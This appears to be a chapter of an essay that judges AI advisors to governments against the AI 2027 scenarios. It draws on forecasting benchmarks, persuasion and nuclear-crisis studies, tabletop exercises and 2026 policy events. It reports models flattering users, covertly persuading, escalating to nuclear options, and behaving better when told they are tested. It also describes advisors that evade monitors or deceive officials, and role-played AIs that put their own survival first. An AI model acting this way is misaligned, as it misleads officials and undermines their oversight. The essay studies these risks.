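The better endings in these scenarios depend on an AI that gives good advice, such as Safer-3 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* or Elara-3 in the branch with competing AIs. Shulman's case for such advisors holds only if they are competent and verifiably honest, and if officials use their advice. Of these conditions, researchers have mostly measured competence, and they have measured it best in forecasting.

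### Forecasting

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one made by the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it answered 7% and gave its reasons and 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 5–10%. The two AIs might have agreed because they read the same websites, and nobody will know until 2040 whether they were right. The FutureSearch forecast cost $8, so a minister's office could ask 100 such questions for $800.

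The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions ask about statistics such as share prices and conflict records. Market questions come from prediction sites and often require judgement about one-off events, so they are more like the questions officials face. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

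On the forecasting scale that Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, answering 50% to every question scores 50, and always being certain and right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and models with no special tuning just over 61. Even the best forecasters therefore score much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction.

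The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones AI systems answer now, so the Institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares current AI systems with human forecasts from two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the Institute agrees that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

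A comparison by Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems forecast the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how far a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots, on average, per question.

| Round | Professionals' lead over the bots |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 points |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
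| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A government wouldn't get better forecasts just by consulting more AIs. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the ten best bots, and trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and bots, on August 20, 2026 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems finished first and second in September (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the cup before. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. He doesn't think they prove that AI is as good as people, but he no longer thinks anyone can dismiss it.

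### Why policy advice needs more than this

Most of these questions are about what will happen. An official choosing a policy needs to know what would happen under each option, and why. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes two harder kinds of forecast. A conditional forecast might give the chance of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election, while a causal forecast would estimate whether their victory would itself make the economy worse.

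The answers can differ a lot, because a bad economy might be the reason the Democrats win. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being bad in 2026, and the Democrats have an 80% chance of winning if it is and 20% if it isn't. Suppose also that the economy has an 80% chance of staying the same in 2027, whoever wins. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is then 68% after a Democratic victory and 32% after a Republican one, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

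The Oversight Committee could make the same mistake about Agent-4. Governments would probably pause AI development only after alarming evidence, so disasters might be more common after a pause even if pausing prevented many of them. An advisor could therefore accurately forecast a higher chance of disaster "if we pause", and the committee would be wrong to treat that forecast as an argument against pausing.

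One remedy is to include more of the circumstances in the forecast. An AI could consider every combination of ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the economy was already bad or the country was at war, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten facts make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of people but takes fairly little compute for an AI. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method would still fail if it left out an important fact.

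According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional forecasts roughly a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as if they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to thought current systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasting and would improve gradually. The Institute is preparing a new test.

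Causal forecasts are even harder to score, because researchers can't rerun history with a different decision. The Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's actual effect with the AI's prediction. The real world is much harder to predict than *Freeciv*, but the tests may at least show how much worse AIs are at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

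Officials in a takeoff would also need good forecasts of AI itself, and the record of such forecasts is poor. Alexander says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts don't think this is a special problem. In summer 2026, for example, the forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems with million-dollar prizes, that year. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

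This weakness could spoil forecasts on many other subjects. When FutureSearch explained its 7% estimate for colds, it set aside the possibility of "transformative AI acceleration", while in *AI 2027*, medicine can cure most diseases by 2029. An advisor that expected AI to progress at an ordinary pace could be wrong about health, jobs and the military balance at once, and officials would get no warning from its good record in years when AI progressed more slowly.

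Harford points out that officials also learn from making forecasts. A planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think through events that might never happen. A committee that only reads an AI's answer misses this chance to learn, and may find it harder to respond when events differ from the forecast.

### Analysis, guessing and flattery

Much of an advisor's work has no single correct answer. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks of this kind from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. A ministry that chose its advisor by benchmark scores might therefore miss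 a large difference in the quality of their work.

Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a government has AI review its analysts' papers, the AI might therefore favor a worse paper of its own.

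An advisor should also say when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on factual questions they can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, it had found rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Frequent guessing is therefore avoidable, and officials could reasonably demand a low rate before they buy a model.

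Flattery may be harder to guard against, because people can notice it and still trust the flatterer. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They considered the AI advisors more sycophantic than the human ones, but also more rational, trustworthy and convincing. Some of that trust may have been deserved, since the AIs gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. OpenBrain's staff similarly trust Agent-3 even though it flatters them.

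### Persuasion

The advice in that experiment made no difference to what people donated. An official could likewise enjoy talking to an AI and find it convincing without changing his decision.

AI can be far more effective when it sets out to persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 needs only the political skill of a corporate lobbyist, so this part of the scenario no longer requires a superintelligence.

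Agent-5 also slants its advice over many months, but the evidence that today's AI can sway people this way is weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) studied 3,160 people. Whenever a certain economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single, openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

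The difference could decide a committee vote. Suppose ten members each have a 50% chance of voting to give an AI more autonomy, and the proposal needs six votes. It passes 38% of the time. If covert persuasion raised each member's chance by one percentage point, the proposal would pass 40% of the time, while a 21-point increase would raise this to 87%. Officials would probably move less, since they also hear from rivals and experts. Still, the comparison suggests that an advisor that openly argues for its own promotion, as Agent-5 does in November 2027, should worry a committee at least as much as one that drops hints.

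The covert study is less reassuring about facts that officials can't check. Its participants had opinions about the policy and could hear about it elsewhere, but when Agent-5 warns the military about Chinese weapons, the military may have no other source. The study also didn't test an assistant that could broker favors for people who agreed with it.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider, 2024), reported that all five models escalated in some way, often unpredictably, and that in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

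In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concession options.

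Deadlines appeared to matter a great deal. In the four games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. In the eight games with one, it escalated much further and won six. If real advisors behaved this way, officials might test a model in calm conditions, find it restrained, and then get very different advice once a rival was two months behind. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the change.

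The rules of the game may explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so conceding usually brought a player closer to losing. The simulation also included accidents, which sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the player had chosen. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then escalated. Only Google's Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

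The newest study treats the models as advisors instead of leaders. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios based on research into real crises and disputes. They asked eight models to recommend an option to a named country, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers. Scale AI presented the work on December 3 in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). It was a joint project with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

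| Decision | What the models recommended | All five answers the same |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | Nuclear threats or use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model | 43% of questions |
| Whether to join an arms control agreement | Refusal in 41% to 72% | 65% |
| How strongly to oppose another state's nuclear program | Mostly a moderate response | 63% |
| Whether to seek nuclear weapons | Almost always no | 99% |

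Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers about escalation, but the models recommended threatening to use them much more often. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so easily could help normalize such threats.

The inconsistency may be a more immediate problem for officials. On 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If members of an Oversight Committee each privately asked the same AI about a crisis, they could get opposite advice, each believing it was the AI's settled answer. Asking repeatedly would reveal the disagreement, but a consistent advisor isn't necessarily a safe one. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

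Recommendations also depended on which country was asking. On average, the models chose nuclear options 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This might be bias or a sensible response to each country's position. For example, a quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, at most 8 percentage points.

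The multiple-choice format probably made the models look less cooperative than they were. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A real advisor could have proposed that from the start. The study also has no human answers for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than a president's staff.

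In other experiments, fairly small changes can affect the advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixes the first nine rounds of a crisis and has AI advisors decide the last one, varying only the language of the prompt. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more when a dispute over Greenland was framed around coercion. One reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies, because it justified its actions in legal and institutional language. A government that monitored its advisor only for false statements could miss such escalation.

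Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, with a drop for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success was the main factor for 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties were the main factor for 12.

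Chupilkin interprets this as the models responding to what the prompt told them, not as deception. But the behavior weakens assurances that rely on testing, like the one OpenBrain gives the President. Officials would learn more by comparing a model's answers in obvious tests with its answers in what looks like ordinary work.

It is hard to predict from any of these games what an AI would advise in a real crisis. A model might escalate because the rules reward it, because it was trained on a lot of Cold War strategy, or because it treats the crisis as fiction. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and concluded that nobody yet knows why models escalate. Most of the models in these studies are also older than the best now available, and a system that a defense ministry set up with its own instructions and documents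 might behave differently.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames with language models are useful stress tests because they can expose dangerous behavior, but that a good result doesn't prove a model is safe. He thinks governments should not base plans or crisis decisions on such a game without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The games also leave out the official who receives the advice and can reject it. Jensen and colleagues therefore want researchers to give the same scenarios to human experts, and to study whether a model's tendencies change the decisions of the people who consult it.

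## How exercises and real events compare with the stories

Unlike wargames between AI models, tabletop exercises have people making the officials' decisions.

Three series of exercises come closest to the takeoff scenarios. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the game behind *AI 2027*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews four years of Intelligence Rising, a game in which governments and companies race to build advanced AI. RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, has run hundreds of shorter crisis simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

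| Series | Runs | Usual length | Players in a game | Who plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Over 30 | 4 hours | 8–14 | AI company researchers, congressional staffers, journalists |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 in the study | 4–5 hours | Usually 8–12 | Mostly students, researchers, think tanks and companies |
| RAND's "Day After" games | Hundreds | 2 hours | 10–16 | Current and former officials, analysts |

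### The AI Futures Project's games

The AI Futures Project's game starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this point because it thinks governments are unlikely to intervene much earlier, an assumption the game therefore can't test.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a simulation with about a dozen players, including a President, his chief of staff and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its goals. It put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, though its values weren't evil.

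Most of the AI Futures Project's games end with superintelligence. Governments are sometimes "asleep at the wheel" and let the leading company take over. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The project doesn't say how often each outcome occurs. The games aren't independent evidence for *AI 2027*, because its writers used about 25 of them to develop the story.

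Two variants suggest that it matters which government is competent. In one, a capable and worried American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the capable one, but it had nothing to offer an America that was ahead and unwilling to compromise, and the AIs won easily. Everyone important in that game eventually needed an AI advisor, and the AIs used conflicts between people to get what they wanted. Two games are very little evidence, but they fit Plan A's assumption that the leading country has to make the offer.

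### Slow governments and broken agreements

Intelligence Rising usually has four teams: the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose their actions without seeing one another's choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The game's co-creator Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that "we've spent a lot of time" trying to shorten it "and it just doesn't work".

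Governments in these games mostly reacted to the previous problem. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies automated jobs on a large scale or approached the most advanced AI in the game. When governments did act early on safety, they sometimes shifted their attention to other goals in later turns.

This closely resembles Washington in *AI 2027*, but partly because of the game's rules. The designers deliberately had companies race ahead unless governments planned for it, and each team gets only two policy actions per turn, fewer than a real government could take in that time.

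Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each team privately whether it would cheat, and usually at least one team with a lot of AI research capacity chose to. Agreements are fragile partly because everyone has to keep them. If each of four teams independently has an 80% chance of complying, all four comply only 41% of the time. At 95% each, that rises to 81%, which is why Plan A puts so much effort into inspections.

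Teams that waited until the end to negotiate rarely found terms that satisfied both countries. Teams did best when they recognized the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on ways to check compliance. These results cast doubt on a treaty like the one in the slowdown ending, which the two governments sign in July 2028 after months of arms racing. But superintelligent AIs enforce that treaty, and no group of players could test whether they would succeed.

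In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders make threats or offer concessions instead. If the games are realistic, being only slightly ahead may be more dangerous than it is in the story.

The study is weaker evidence about particular governments. It lists no government body among its categories of player groups, and most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America. They tended to play China as more consistent and careful than the United States, which may reflect their own assumptions more than how Beijing would act. Even Americans had trouble switching between a Democratic and a Republican president. The findings also come from the memories of three facilitators who had designed the game, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

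### What officials did in RAND's crises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND scenario about a robot insurgency. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories.

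The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war, which would call for military moves to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both. Officials in *AI 2027* never face this choice, because Agent-4 doesn't attack anyone openly. But a misaligned advisor could steer officials toward the wrong response by blaming a foreign government for something the AI had done itself.

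Players also found steps that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating datacenters that might be infected. They wanted a plan for shutting down compromised machines and thought the government didn't have one.

They expected to need the AI companies' help to understand the attack, because those companies employ most of the experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played a Cabinet whose government had funded FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The officials could not evaluate the model independently, so they relied on what the developer chose to share. Acting against the developer would have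 meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted.

This is close to the President's position in *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain assures him in August 2027 that its AI is obedient. RAND built some of the dependence into the scenario it wrote. Still, real officials in three countries recognized the problem and asked for their own technical experts, which nobody in the White House does in *AI 2027*.

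The European officials also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis. They wanted governments to agree beforehand on what would count as one. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the Cabinet lost the influence it had through FlowGPT's developer.

Officials who get the same briefing can still disagree about what to do. In a second *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months, and an American company then says it has AGI and asks for government support. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding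 with China. Their disagreement makes the Oversight Committee's 6–4 split believable.

In the largest published set of exercises, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), also in *Infinite Potential*, had 119 people respond to the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The participants weighed restricting AI models against pursuing the people likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better early warning of outbreaks, one of the defenses that Buterin thinks the race ending neglects.

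### What role-play can't show

In these exercises, a person has to play the superintelligence. Adler, who has played one, admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game in which AI experts and former officials responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world, which took a few months. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that they had lost, because they expected the AI to find some way to regain power. They may have been right, but the game is evidence only of what they believed it would do.

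Role-play probably makes governments look faster than they are. RAND's players work through a week-long crisis in two hours, all in the same room and with no lawyers to consult. Role-play could also make governments look more reckless, because players don't face the consequences of starting a war.

The exercises provide the least evidence about AI advice. A human expert briefs RAND's players, and Intelligence Rising has no advisors. The AI Futures Project's games let an AI character advise people, but the person playing it can't know far more than everyone else or build months of trust in an afternoon. An official who doubts the advice only has to argue with a human player such as Adler, which is much easier than arguing with Safer-4.

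### The record of political predictions

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the best-known AI forecasters have been much better at predicting technology than politics. In his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. He was also about right on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But AI propaganda surged less than he had feared, and the internet didn't split into separate ideological systems. He now thinks he was probably wrong that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. AI has since proved very persuasive in experiments, so he may have been wrong mainly about how people would use AI.

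Nardo considers the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* roughly on track but says one of its political forecasts was wrong. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. If they remain separate, each would have less computing power than the scenario's DeepCent, so America's lead might be safer. But Beijing would also have to control all of them before it could promise a pause.

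Most of the government scenes in *AI 2027* are set in the future, so one miss doesn't establish a pattern. Lifland and Kokotajlo's fuller grading found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it measured technical progress, so it is little help in judging the government scenes. Readers can check one other political date: officials in the story first become seriously interested in an AI's hacking ability in February 2027. Nardo dates the real political awakening to mid-2026, after Claude Mythos, which would put real officials at least six months ahead of those in the story.

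Forecasters could predict AI progress by extending lines on a graph, but nobody has a similar graph for how Democrats will think about AI risk or who most influences Trump's views. Nardo's impression is that the AI Futures Project's models therefore treat the political response as "exogenous", meaning that forecasters set it as an input instead of predicting it. For example, the group's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 applies if companies don't deliberately slow down.

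Fast progress can itself cause a political response, which forecasts that assume no intervention leave out. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody intervenes. If there is also a 30% chance that alarmed governments prevent it, the overall probability is 42%. These forecasts are still useful to officials, who mostly need to know what will happen if they do nothing.

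Nardo also thinks the forecasts are becoming less precise. Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 post alone during a weekend workshop and gave one version of events, while a team spent months on *AI 2027* and still gave wide ranges of dates. The ranges could also mean that the team was more candid about its uncertainty.

### Government conduct in 2026

Four episodes allow a more direct comparison with the stories.

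| Episode | Who knew first | Who advised | Who decided | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos and the June order | Anthropic, then the White House | Industry, and officials worried about safety | President Trump | Postponed in May, signed June 2 |
| Calls to slow AI, September and October | Companies, then the public | Company leaders | The White House | Voluntary accord in September; 120-day review from October |
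| Amodei's plan, November | The public | Amodei for it, Sacks against | Congress would have to | Still a proposal |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, December | Anthropic and OpenAI, then the US government | The two companies | US agencies | Official warning three days before the companies' announcement |

Mythos alarmed the White House, but the order Trump signed in June still left the review of new models voluntary. In July, Axios described his administration as having only just come around to AI safety. The President in *AI 2027* makes a similar compromise in February 2027, when he rejects nationalization but tightens security.

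By September, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and other leaders of companies building AI, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, had backed him, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The White House instead got six companies to accept a voluntary accord, and in October it set up the Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose includes keeping America in the lead. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American leadership as a matter of national security lets the administration reject a slowdown as dangerous.

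*AI 2027* depicts the fear of falling behind accurately but reverses the roles of the President and the company leaders. In its race ending, OpenBrain's leaders persuade a President to keep going when he might have negotiated. In late 2026, several of the most important company leaders would have publicly supported a real President who wanted to slow down. Their support may be partly self-interested, since a rule that binds everyone would put each of them at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone.

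In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He also wanted outside testing and for the government to have the power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an advisor to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it claimed to restrain. Sacks is also a technology investor, so his role resembles that of the fictional President's industry advisors.

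The wait would have made a large difference to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain starts using Agent-4 in September 2027, so it couldn't have used Agent-4 to design Agent-5 until November at the earliest. The researchers' memo and the leak to the press would both have come before then. However, a wait of 60 to 90 days would have used up OpenBrain's entire two-month lead, unless DeepCent had to wait too. If overall progress were about 1.7 times the ordinary rate, as estimated for November 2026, a company would lose at most about five months of ordinary progress from the same wait.

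Officials moved fastest on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government before the public, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026). On December 2, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The published accounts don't give the date when the companies first told officials, so the government's full response time is unknown.

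Of the four cases, this is the closest to officials acting on an AI's advice, and it went fairly well. An ally learned of the finding early, unlike in *AI 2027*, where the allies learn in October that their access is out of date. Experts could also check the finding without trusting the AI, because a method for breaking encryption can be tested. A warning that China is building secret weapons, like the one Agent-5 gives the military, would be much harder to check. The public is less able to check the finding than the experts, because the companies have withheld their methods and haven't named the algorithms.

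The companies knew about both Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses before the officials did, just as OpenBrain knows about its own AI's abilities first. The officials responded fastest to technical flaws with known remedies, and slowest when the remedy was to give up some of America's lead.

### Whether a scenario can change what it predicts

At least one of the officials whose decisions *AI 2027* tries to predict, Vice President JD Vance, has read it. If he and others acted earlier because of it, its political predictions would turn out wrong and look too pessimistic, even though the scenario had the effect its writers hoped for.

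So far there is little sign that *AI 2027* influenced the events it forecast. The scenario came out in April 2025, and the administration began to take AI safety seriously more than a year later, after a real model, Mythos, had alarmed it. *AI 2027* may have helped officials understand what they were seeing, but Mythos is the simpler explanation for the change. It is also hard to see how the scenario could have caused its clearest political miss, since Chinese companies had their own reasons to keep competing.

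A scenario could also make its predictions come true. A reader might conclude from the race ending that AI can betray its users, or that China will steal the best model and stay two months behind. The second conclusion supports racing, and Vance himself questioned a pause because China might not join it.

Exercises may influence officials more directly than the stories, because players have to make the decisions themselves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in some players' beliefs, though this was only the facilitators' impression. Congressional staffers have played the AI Futures Project's game, and RAND's players include people who could sit in the real meetings. RAND could test a scenario's influence by giving half of its groups *AI 2027* to read beforehand and comparing the two halves' recommendations to the President.
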